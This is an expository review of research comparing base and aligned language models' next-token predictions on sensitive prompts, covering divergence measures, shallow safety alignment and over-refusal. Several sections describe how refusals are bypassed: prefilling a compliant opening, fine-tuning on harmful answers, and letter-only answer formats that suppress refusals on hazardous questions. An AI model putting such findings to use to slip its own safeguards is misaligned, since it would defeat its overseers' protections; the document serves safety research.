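# How post-training changes a language model's next-token predictions on sensitive content near the refusal boundary

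## Base models, aligned models and how their predictions are compared

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. Developers build one in two phases. Pretraining on ordinary text produces a *base model*, which continues whatever it receives as if it were part of a document. *Post-training*, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an *aligned model*, the released chat or instruct version that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The two models normally share an architecture and a vocabulary, so a researcher can give both the same text and compare their predictions directly.

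The two models' predictions will often be close after a request for a bread recipe. On sensitive content (violence, sex, slurs, weapons, disputed politics), they may differ from the first word, because the aligned model begins a refusal where the base model would continue the text. The gap may grow with *explicitness*, which is how openly a text states its sensitive content rather than implying it, or it may be widest at intermediate levels, near the point where refusal begins. Testing these possibilities requires measuring the gap, and several ordinary measurement choices can create a gap or make one disappear.

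### Tokens, logits and next-token distributions

Models read and write in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, a rare word breaks into several, and the vocabulary of a current model runs from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred thousand. At each position in a text the network produces one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

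p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(w) / T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The result is the *next-token distribution*. To write an answer, a program draws one token from this distribution (or takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding), appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. Early tokens strongly affect later ones, so an answer that starts with an apology seldom turns into a set of instructions.

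### What each training stage does

Pretraining shows the network real text and penalises it, at each position, by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family whose data and checkpoints are all public. The models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics and question answering, then trained on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The midtraining mix includes instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the models for post-training. A recent base model has therefore probably seen a good deal of assistant-like text before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

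Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same penalty but changes the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as training on pairs of prompts and responses, from which the model learns to follow instructions and format its answers. Human annotators or another model write the responses. If the responses to harmful prompts are refusals, the model learns to assign a high probability to refusal openings after similar prompts.

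Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the other. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on such comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods keep the model close to its starting point, and the ideal result is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted towards preferred answers. This stage can make refusals more or less likely, because the chosen response can be a refusal paired with a harmful answer or a useful answer paired with a needless refusal.

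In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from a fixed rule such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is correct. Developers have long subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of this stage. Lambert says in the post-training lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that developers are dropping this penalty from the 2026 recipes for tool-using models, and that GLM-5 and the Kimi models train without it. Nothing in those models' training objective therefore limits how far they drift from the reference model.

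The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning for OLMo 2 7B, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage for Apertus 1.5 8B. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Instruct version of Olmo 3 is fine-tuned on long reasoning traces before its own instruction tuning starts. These families are useful here because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can see which stage introduces a change. For other families, researchers may have only the base model and the final model, or just one of them. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no public base model.

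### The refusal boundary

Take three questions about locks.

- Mild: "How does a pin tumbler lock work?"
- Borderline: "How do people open a pin tumbler lock without the key?"
- Overt: "How do I open my neighbour's front door tonight and take her television?"

The borderline question could come from a hobbyist, a locksmith, a novelist or a burglar. An aligned model will nearly always answer the mild question and nearly always refuse the overt one. The *refusal boundary* is the range of prompts between them where the model passes from mostly answering to mostly refusing. It is a range because the same model may answer a borderline prompt once and refuse it the next time. Researchers call it *over-refusal* when a model refuses the mild question because it resembles the overt one. Developers now generate prompts around this range. The generator in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) produces two prompts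 on one topic, one asking for factual or historical information and the other for something like propaganda or incitement. It randomly sets the strength of the refusal case to clear 40% of the time, borderline 40% and mixed 20%.

Finding the refusal boundary requires sampling several responses to each prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four aligned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt 20 times (five random seeds at each of four temperatures). A judge model classified the responses as refusals, partial answers or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts were unstable, meaning they received more than one classification. Some of this variation comes from the judging, since two judge models agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.62). Instability also varied by topic, from none of the prompts in the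 small self-harm group to 89% in the copyright group. Prompts with openly harmful words were slightly more stable than the others, though the correlation is weak (0.18). These results are consistent with a boundary that depends more on how disputable the harm is than on how strong the words are.

Many studies of refusal deliberately exclude prompts near the refusal boundary. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) samples 25 outputs for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and keeps a prompt as "consistently refusing" or "consistently complying" only if at least 80% of its outputs fall clearly on that side. This filter is sensible for collecting clean examples of refusal, but it discards the prompts near the boundary.

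Refusal also comes in degrees. The judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades it from 1 to 5. Grade 2 covers hedged or limited answers, grade 3 is a plain refusal, and grade 5 is a shutdown that blocks even safe, related requests. A measure that only checks for an opening like "I can't" would miss most grade 2 responses.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

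Call the aligned model's next-token distribution A and the base model's B. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence comes in two directions:

KL(A‖B) = Σ A(v) · ln( A(v) / B(v) )

KL(B‖A) = Σ B(v) · ln( B(v) / A(v) )

The sums run over every token v in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Each divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and neither has an upper limit. Each is a weighted average of log-ratios, with weights given by the aligned model's probabilities in KL(A‖B) and the base model's in KL(B‖A).

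The Jensen-Shannon divergence first takes the midpoint of the two distributions, M = (A + B) / 2, and measures both against that:

JS(A, B) = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M)

It is the same whichever model comes first, and it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

Now shrink the vocabulary to four tokens, the last of which opens a refusal. After some borderline prompt the base model gives them probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and the aligned model (0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.80). Token by token,

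KL(A‖B) = −0.161 − 0.090 − 0.055 + 2.218 = 1.91 nats

KL(B‖A) = 0.805 + 0.538 + 0.165 − 0.139 = 1.37 nats

and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.33 nats, a little under half its maximum. In KL(A‖B) the refusal token accounts for everything and the other three pull the total down. In KL(B‖A) the three ordinary continuations do the work, because the base model favoured them and the aligned model has pushed them aside.

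The difference in character appears when the base model is less likely to refuse, for example if its probability for the refusal token falls from 0.05 to 0.0005 and the other 0.0495 moves to the first token.

| Measure | Base gives refusal 0.05 | Base gives refusal 0.0005 | Responds mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(A‖B) | 1.91 | 5.59 | tokens the aligned model favours and the base model found improbable |
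| KL(B‖A) | 1.37 | 1.63 | base continuations that the aligned model suppresses |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.33 | 0.42 | how much probability has moved, up to a ceiling |
| Rank of the refusal token under the base model | 4th | 4th | order only |

The aligned model is the same in both columns, yet KL(A‖B) nearly triples. A study that reports only this direction may therefore be reporting how rare refusals were in the base model, while reporting only KL(B‖A) can miss that rarity entirely.

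Post-training uses both directions of KL divergence. Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the training data to the model, which forces the model to spread probability over everything the data contain. Reinforcement learning with the drift penalty minimises the opposite direction, measured on the model's own samples, so the model tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring kinds of answer. The drift penalty has the same form as KL(A‖B), which rises sharply when post-training adds a refusal, but its reference is usually a model that has already been through SFT.

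*Sparse but Critical* (2026), which compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, gives three reasons for preferring Jensen-Shannon divergence to KL. Jensen-Shannon is symmetric, and it has an upper bound, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. The third reason is practical. To save memory, researchers often store only the most probable tokens at each position, and if a token appears on only one model's list, KL may be undefined, while Jensen-Shannon still has a value.

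Much of the literature relies on simpler measures, such as the rank of the aligned model's top token in the base model's list. *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) calls a position unshifted if the aligned model's top token is also the base model's top token, marginal if the base model ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. The refusal token in the example is at a shifted position. Rank is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether the base model gave the fourth-ranked token a probability of one in twenty or one in two thousand.

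Another method compares the log-probability of a fixed text under the two models, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the text's tokens. Neither model has to generate the text, so the method works even for sentences that an aligned model would never produce, including ones with a slur in them. The difference between the two sums is harder to interpret. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which scores the diversity of texts, uses a base model as its scorer because an instruction-tuned one may give systematically different probabilities to text that follows or violates its alignment training, and so mix fluency with alignment. Researchers studying alignment are interested in that mixture, but they can't tell from a low score alone whether the model avoids the content or a chat assistant just doesn't write in that style.

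Finally, one can add up the probability of all the ways a refusal might begin. For a list S of refusal openings and a prompt x, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) computes

P(refuse | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every opening y in S

where P(y | x) is the product of the token probabilities in that opening. Everything hangs on the list. If one opening is the beginning of another, the sum counts the same probability twice. And the list in this case includes "No," which is also how an ordinary answer to a yes-or-no question starts.

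Some papers shorten the list to single words. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares eight refusal tokens, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", with eight compliance tokens, such as "Sure" and "Here". Others use one token. *SDialog* (2025) reports that in Llama-3 8B Instruct the word "I" has an average first-token probability of 0.95 after harmful requests, while after harmless ones the probability is spread over many openings. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on the written answers of a later Llama model and found that 99.5% of the refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of the other answers. The test covers that aligned model on questions about hazardous knowledge and doesn't carry over to a base model, for which "I" also opens diary entries, forum posts and much fiction.

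### Choices that create or hide a difference

An aligned model is trained to respond to prompts in a *chat template*, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model may have had little training on those tokens, so every choice of prompt format complicates the comparison. If both models get the template, the base model's input contains unfamiliar markup. If both get plain text, the aligned model's input lacks the format used in its post-training. If each gets its own format, the prompts differ, and part of the measured gap comes from the formatting.

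The effect of prompt format on these comparisons varies in size. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives its instruct model the chat template but its base model three worked examples, because base models do not reliably follow bare instructions. In one experiment, giving the instruct model the base model's format changes its average score. The appendix to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removes the template in stages (boundary tokens, then role tags, then everything but the bare harmful query) and measures the safety of distilled models at each stage. No single part of the template explained the loss of safety, but the formatting substantially changed the size of that loss.

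Small differences in tokenization also matter. A letter with a space before it and the same letter without one can be different tokens, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) treats the choice between them as an experimental condition when reading answers to multiple-choice questions. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compares one model's predictions for the same message under different role labels. Before computing a KL divergence, it deletes the control tokens from each distribution and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In a comparison of base and aligned models, the same step would partly solve the problem of markup by keeping disagreements about turn markers from being counted as disagreements about content.

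The comparison also depends on the text that precedes the position under study. To compare two models' predictions for the twentieth token of an answer, both must be given the same first nineteen tokens, and one has to choose where those tokens come from. Lin and colleagues generate an answer from the aligned model by greedy decoding and feed it to the base model one token at a time. When the aligned model refuses a prompt, this choice hides much of the difference between the models. Once the shared text reads "I'm sorry, but I can't", the base model will also predict more apology, so the two distributions look alike, even though the base model on its own might have answered the question. Using the base model's answer as the shared text causes the opposite distortion, because the aligned model is then predicting the next token of a reply it would not have started.

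*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses both kinds of text and matches the direction of the divergence to the writer. On the base model's completions it computes KL from the base model to the trained one, and on the trained model's completions the reverse. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, put the underlying point in a formula. The probability of an answer splits into the probability of its opening c and the probability of the continuation y given that opening:

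p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Post-training can change either factor, but comparing models on shared text after the opening measures only the second. The opening strongly affects refusal. In the same study, fixing the first few tokens of a base model's reply made it refuse harmless and harmful requests alike with some openings, and refuse selectively or comply with others. Differences as small as punctuation and spacing could change the result.

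Temperature is easier to handle, as long as everyone states it. In the four-token example, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens both distributions. The refusal token rises from 0.80 to 0.98 in the aligned model and falls from 0.05 to 0.007 in the base model, so KL(A‖B) climbs from 1.91 to 4.76 nats even though neither network has changed. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model always picks the most likely token, so a prompt with a 51% chance of refusal looks the same as one with 99%.

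Aligned models also have sharper next-token distributions than base models on harmless questions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computes exact answer distributions for 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that have to pick a number. In one pair, the base model's most likely number is 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the tuned model gives 15 a probability of 0.993. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems, the most likely first token has a probability of 0.995 in the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B and a much lower probability in its base model. A large divergence at the first token of a sensitive answer is therefore little evidence, by itself, of an effect specific to sensitive content. A study also has to show that this divergence is larger than the one at the first token of comparable harmless answers, measured in the same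 way.

Researchers must also choose whether to measure divergence at the first token or over the whole answer. For a whole answer, they usually report the mean divergence per token. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025), for example, averages both KL directions and Jensen-Shannon divergence over the length of an answer. This average can hide a decision to refuse that shows up mainly in the first token. If a 100-token answer has a divergence of 1.91 nats at the first token and 0.01 at each of the others, the mean is only 0.03. Measuring only the first token avoids this but has a different problem.

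### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Researchers often score a model on multiple-choice questions without having it generate any text. They compare the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and so on as the first token, and take the highest as its answer. This is reasonable for a base model in a question-and-answer format. An aligned model, however, may put most of its first-token probability on "Sure" or the start of an apology, leaving little for the letters.

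*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) measured how often a chat model's most probable answer letter differs from the choice in its written answer, which a trained classifier extracted. The study put 414 opinion questions from American surveys to six chat models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral, with the options in ten different orders. The letter and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time in Llama 2 7B Chat and 13.3% of the time in the 70B version. Refusals accounted for a large part of the disagreement. The 7B model refused up to 51.4% of the questions in writing and the 70B model fewer than 10%, counting answers that picked a listed "Refused" option. But a considerable share of the mismatches had nothing to do with safety. When the prompt contained a sample answer with the letter C, C was the 70B model's most probable letter about 85% of the time, while its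 written answers were spread much more evenly.

The two methods also disagreed on factual questions. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the 7B model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. In one subject, moral scenarios, it refused every question in writing, so the first-token method counted answers that the model never gave.

Those models are old now, and even among them the mismatch was smaller in larger models. In later work on surveys, *Survey Response Generation* (2025) treats the plain first-token reading, a reading restricted to the listed options, and a reading after a fixed phrase such as "My answer is" as separate methods. However, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that first-token probabilities closely track the answers from repeated generation on World Values Survey questions.

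The newer result from Epifantsev and colleagues suggests how both findings can be true. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each both as an open question, sampled eight or ten times, and as multiple choice with an instruction to output only a letter. About 10% of Llama's answers to the open questions were refusals, compared with about 1% of Qwen's. Almost none of the multiple-choice answers were refusals, even on questions that the model usually refused in open form, and it chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on the rest. The drop in refusals came from the instruction to output only a letter. On questions that Llama usually refused, the probability that its answer would begin with a refusal was about 0.5 when the options were listed without that instruction and about 0.05 when the instruction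 was included.

A strict answer format can thus make the first token and the written answer agree by removing the refusal from both. In the 2024 data, too, stricter instructions generally went with fewer mismatches and fewer refusals. Close agreement on a survey with fixed options is good evidence that the letters match what the model writes in that format, but it doesn't show whether the model would have answered the same question without the format.

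## Where in an answer the two models part

On ordinary questions, most of the change that post-training makes to a model's predictions is in the words that open and organise a reply, and the change shrinks as the answer goes on. Researchers have found a similar early peak in responses to harmful requests, and some concluded that safety training affects only the first few tokens. How credible that conclusion is depends on how much of the peak also appears on harmless questions and whether it persists under other training methods.

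### Ordinary questions

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared three aligned models with their base models, using 1,000 instructions from nine existing test sets. They classified each token in the aligned model's answers by how highly the base model ranked it. For Llama-2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted (ranked first) and 14.5% were marginal (second or third), which leaves 7.8% shifted. The other two pairs were Llama-2 7B with Vicuna 7B, and Mistral 7B with Mistral-Instruct. Lin and colleagues put the shifted share at 5% to 7% for all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% calculated from their Llama-2 figures. Either way, the share is small and hardly differs between the models that had only supervised fine-tuning (Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct) and the one that also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback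 (Llama-2's chat version).

The tokens that shift are mostly stylistic. "Thank" and "Hello" open a reply politely, "Here" introduces a list, and "Rem" is the first piece of "Remember", which starts a closing reminder. Words of caution and refusal ("However", "Instead", "cannot", "sorry") also shift often. Tokens that carry facts mostly stay the same. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model would have picked most of the same tokens for the breed's name, weight and length. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that post-training mainly teaches a model how an assistant talks, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. They also tested base models without further training, putting a system prompt and three worked examples in front of each question. Strong base models prompted this way matched or beat Mistral-Instruct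 and Llama-2 70B Chat on the same 1,000 instructions.

A small share of shifted positions can still produce a completely different answer. The two Llama-2 models have different top tokens at roughly 22% of positions. If those positions were scattered at random, greedy decoding from the base model would diverge from the aligned model's text after four or five tokens. The 77.7% agreement applies only when the base model predicts each token from the aligned model's preceding text, not from its own.

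The two models disagree most near the start of an answer. Averaged over the 1,000 answers, the KL divergence between them falls as the answer goes on, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rises to nearly 1. The average rank of that token in the base model's predictions drops below five soon after the fifth position.

Part of the early gap arises because a base model given a bare question may not continue with a reply. It may repeat the question, add more questions, or give background, since a document could plausibly continue in any of these ways. This is partly why it gives "Thank" a low probability. After five or six tokens of a courteous answer, the text is clearly a reply.

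### How post-training narrows the choice of words

The comparison above uses a shared text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead let each model write its own answers and measured how much choice it had at each step. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

B(x) = exp( H(Y | x) / N )

Here H(Y | x) is the entropy of the whole answer Y to prompt x, and N is the answer's length in tokens. A branching factor of 12 means that the next token at each step is as uncertain as the roll of a fair twelve-sided die, and a factor of 1 means that only one token is possible. Yang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models at a temperature of 1, and at each step kept only the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

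Across exam questions, news writing, stories and other tasks, the aligned models' branching factor was typically two to five times lower than the base models'. At the start of an answer it could be ten times lower, for instance 1.2 against 12. The size of the gap depends on the setting, though. On science exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for Llama-3 70B and 1.28 for its instruct version.

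The branching factor also falls along the answer in base models, which have had no alignment training. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of a model's text with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped where the random tokens ended and then fell again. So the model's own growing text is enough to narrow its next-token choices on average, though individual tokens can widen them again. Post-training lowers the branching factor and makes its early drop steeper.

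Late in an answer, both models are predicting from the same long text, which leaves few sensible continuations, so their predictions often agree. They can still differ, and the KL divergence is enormous if each model puts nearly all its probability on a different token. But some decline in divergence over the answer is expected for any two competent language models, so researchers who find a decline on harmful text have to ask how much of it comes from this narrowing of continuations.

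Which stage of post-training does the narrowing? Yang and colleagues compared checkpoints on a story-writing task.

| Models | Drop in branching factor from SFT | Further drop from preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% (DPO) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% (DPO) |
| RLHFlow, a public series of checkpoints | 42% (4.05 to 2.35) | 8% (2.35 to 2.17, with DPO or with PPO) |

PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that many developers used for training on human feedback. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the narrowing in two rows and less than half in the other, so its share differs even between two sizes of the same model family. An iterative form of DPO, which collects fresh comparisons on the updated model's answers, undid or avoided part of the loss. These figures are for stories and may not carry over to refusals, where preference training has a more specific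 purpose.

Yang and colleagues also tested how little it takes to narrow a base model's range of likely continuations. The base model, Llama-3 70B, wrote the answers, but whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of those words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped. This suggests that the narrow paths already exist in the base model and that a few words in an assistant's style are enough to lead it into them. It also suggests looking for the difference between the two models in the opening words of a refusal.

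### Harmful requests

Qi, Panda and colleagues (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, position by position, on harmful answers. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards wrote the answers, one for each of 330 harmful requests from eleven categories of misuse. At every position, Qi and colleagues computed the KL divergence from the aligned (chat) model's next-token distribution to the base model's, KL(A‖B).

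The measured divergence depends heavily on the text used to compare the two models. A refusal would have hidden much of the difference between them. Along a harmful answer, the divergence could have stayed high if the aligned model had kept putting probability on backing out of the answer, for example with "however" or "I can't continue", or by ending the list.

In both pairs, the aligned model's predictions diverge from the base model's far more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model does. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

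In their second experiment, Qi and colleagues did the reverse. They began the base models' answers with refusals like those of the aligned models, let the base models continue, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful. The aligned models' refusals are formulaic. Llama-2 Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7% with "I am unable".

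| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2 7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned models gave harmful answers 0% (Llama-2) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the time without a supplied opening. Starting a base model's answer with a five-word refusal therefore brings it to about the same level. Pretraining text contains many refusals, and they are seldom followed by the thing refused.

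Across these experiments, the two models differ mostly at the start of an answer. Given the opening of a refusal, the base model usually continues refusing, and given the opening of a harmful answer, the aligned model continues much as the base model would. Post-training could therefore get nearly all of its effect by changing how likely each opening is. But it also makes a model more likely to continue a refusal once it has started. After a bare "I apologize", each base model went back to harmful content about one time in seven, while the aligned models never did.

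If an aligned model does not open with its usual refusal, for whatever reason, it becomes much more likely to continue with a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates refusals written by people, who don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to penalise what would follow one.

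They also describe the divergence as a budget, most of which goes on the first few tokens. The metaphor comes from the drift penalty in reinforcement learning, and it fits that penalty exactly only if the aligned model wrote the text. In that case the divergences at the separate positions add up to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers:

KL(whole answers) = E[ Σ KL(A‖B at position t) ]

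The sum runs over positions t, and the average E is over answers y drawn from the aligned model. The training objective therefore doesn't penalize the total divergence on harmful text written by someone else. Divergence is low late in such text because training rarely reached those contexts.

Two things limit what this result shows about sensitive content in general. The requests are all overt (the chat version of Llama-2 answered none of them harmfully), so the curve describes prompts far past the refusal boundary. Lin and colleagues also found a high start followed by a decline on mostly ordinary questions, so the pattern may not be specific to sensitive content.

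### Base-favored tokens

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares harmful contexts with benign ones. It calls a token "base-favored" if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does at the same position in the same text. Each harmful context combines a request from the same collection of 330 with the start of a reply that complies. The benign contexts come from Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions.

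| Position in the reply | Base-favored tokens, harmful contexts | Base-favored tokens, benign contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 45 | 30 |
| 15 and later | 35 | 25 |

Harmful contexts have 50% more such tokens than benign ones early in the answer, and still have 40% more fifteen tokens in. The count declines only mildly over that span, by 22% in harmful contexts and 17% in benign ones.

The KL divergence falls more steeply than the count of tokens that lost probability. For Llama-3.1 8B on harmful requests, Bach and colleagues report a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. The two measures can differ because KL also reflects how much the predictions changed. "Shallow" is a fair description of the divergence at each late position, but over a reply of several hundred tokens those positions could still contribute most of the total, since four at 0.5 add up to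 more than one at 1.8.

The most frequent base-favored tokens are punctuation, formatting marks, special tokens and common words. Explicitly harmful words are not prominent among them. Bach and colleagues infer that safety training shifts probabilities across the whole vocabulary, changing style and layout as well as willingness to answer. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' list of shifted tokens, which is also mostly small structural words.

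A high count of base-favored tokens can come from thorough post-training just as easily as from incomplete training. This makes their interpretation harder to accept, because they treat these tokens as places where the base model's preferences persist because training was incomplete. Probabilities add up to 1, so whenever post-training raises one token's probability, others have to fall, and every token that falls is base-favored by definition. In the four-token example, the refusal token rises from 0.05 to 0.80, and the three ordinary continuations become base-favored because the training worked.

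The set-up has two smaller problems. The counts compare the Llama-3.1 8B base model with the instruct model from an earlier release, Llama-3 8B, so some of the counted tokens reflect the change of release rather than post-training. This affects both the harmful and benign columns, so the difference between them is more reliable than the raw counts. But only the harmful contexts contain an inserted reply opening. Such an opening may be unusual for an aligned model whatever the subject, and that alone could change its predictions for many tokens.

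### Does training reach late tokens less?

Bach and colleagues also argue that shallow alignment comes from the training loss L, which adds up the next-token penalties at all positions and favours early tokens in two ways. A late token depends on a long context, so its training signal is diluted as it passes back through the attention layers, which carry information between positions. An early token influences every later prediction, so the parameters used to predict it receive a signal from many terms of the sum. If they are right, every method that trains token by token will produce shallow alignment, with the same curve.

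The dilution argument fits poorly with how transformers work. A transformer processes all positions of a training text in parallel, so the error at token 200 passes back through the same number of layers as the error at token 2 and adjusts the same weights. The argument would suit an older recurrent network, which processes text step by step, so that a signal from a late word has to travel back through all the steps before it. In a transformer, signals from late tokens do flow into the internal states at earlier positions, as Bach and colleagues say. But those signals train the earlier states to be useful for predicting late tokens, so it is difficult to see why late predictions would improve less as a result.

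A simpler cause is the size of the error. The gradient, which is the direction and strength with which training adjusts the model, takes this form at the logits:

∂L / ∂z(v) = p(v) − 1 if v is the target token, and p(v) otherwise

Suppose the target is a refusal and the model gives its first token a probability of 0.05. The gradient on that token's logit then has a magnitude of 0.95. A few words later, after "I'm sorry, but I", the model might give the next token a probability of 0.95, which reduces the magnitude to 0.05. The late part of a refusal barely trains the model because the base model could already write it, as the supplied-opening experiment shows. On this account, weak late gradients are a property of refusals, and a text with an unlikely token at position 100 would produce a strong gradient there.

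Measurements by Qi and colleagues fit this account but don't prove it. They trained Llama-2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and recorded the loss and gradient size at each token position. Both were much larger over the first few tokens, to which the aligned model had assigned low probability, and training changed the model's predictions most at those positions. Because the improbable tokens were also the early ones, either their low probability or their position could explain the pattern.

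Testing the two explanations against each other requires text whose surprising part comes late. Qi and colleagues built such text for their proposed remedy, writing answers that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. Training on these answers increased the divergence between the aligned and unaligned models later in harmful text. The examples had changed, but the model was still a transformer trained one token at a time. If token-by-token training were inherently unable to reach late positions, better examples should have made little difference there. The result supports Qi and colleagues' explanation that the usual data contain no late refusals to learn from, and it leaves at most a minor role for Bach and colleagues' mechanism.

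### An early peak without any training

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same early concentration between two models with identical weights. Fu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small post-trained model, with a copy of itself that was also given an instruction to refuse. The copy without the instruction generated answers to 500 harmful prompts. Both copies then predicted every next token of those answers, and Fu and colleagues averaged the two directions of KL divergence between their predictions.

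The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after about the thirtieth. Gradients can't explain this gap because the two networks are identical. The peak appears because refusing and answering call for different words at the start of a reply, and because a reply that is already complying has few natural places to switch to a refusal. However, Qwen3-0.6B may have learned in its own post-training to put refusals at the start, in which case the instruction only triggers that habit.

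Fu and colleagues then tested whether position or wording explains the spike. For each frequent token, they calculated the average divergence expected from its positions and subtracted this from the observed divergence. Most of the divergence remained for words that open a compliant answer ("Here", "Sure", "Certainly") and for markers of a formatted document, such as the asterisks of a bold heading. The divergence is therefore tied to particular words, which happen to be common near the start of an answer.

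The instructed copy then served as the teacher in on-policy self-distillation. The model writes its own answers without the instruction, and training moves its distribution at each token towards the teacher's. Although this training applies to every token, it worked mainly on the early window, where the teacher's and student's predictions differed, and left alone the later positions, where they already agreed. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered safe answers left the model further from the teacher than self-distillation did along the entire sequence, including the early window.

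Fu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is spread evenly across the answer, with too little emphasis on the early decision. Bach and colleagues think that training concentrates on early tokens and changes the later ones too little. Both findings can hold because Bach and colleagues measure how far the aligned model has moved from its base model, while Fu and colleagues measure how far it still is from a teacher model strictly instructed to refuse. The aligned model's early predictions can change more than its later ones and still not be close enough to the teacher's.

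### Training that moves the peak

Some newer safety methods train a model to reason about a request before answering it, and the curve has a different shape for these models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which write out their reasoning before answering. They first fine-tuned each model briefly on examples of assessing the request, identifying the danger and explaining why it is dangerous, refusing, and suggesting something safe. They then used reinforcement learning to reward an explicit safety assessment, harmless content throughout, agreement between reasoning and answer, and usefulness.

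Sun and colleagues then computed the average KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point at each position. It stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but was low on general prompts. The general prompts served as a control, showing that the training had not simply pushed the model away from its starting point everywhere.

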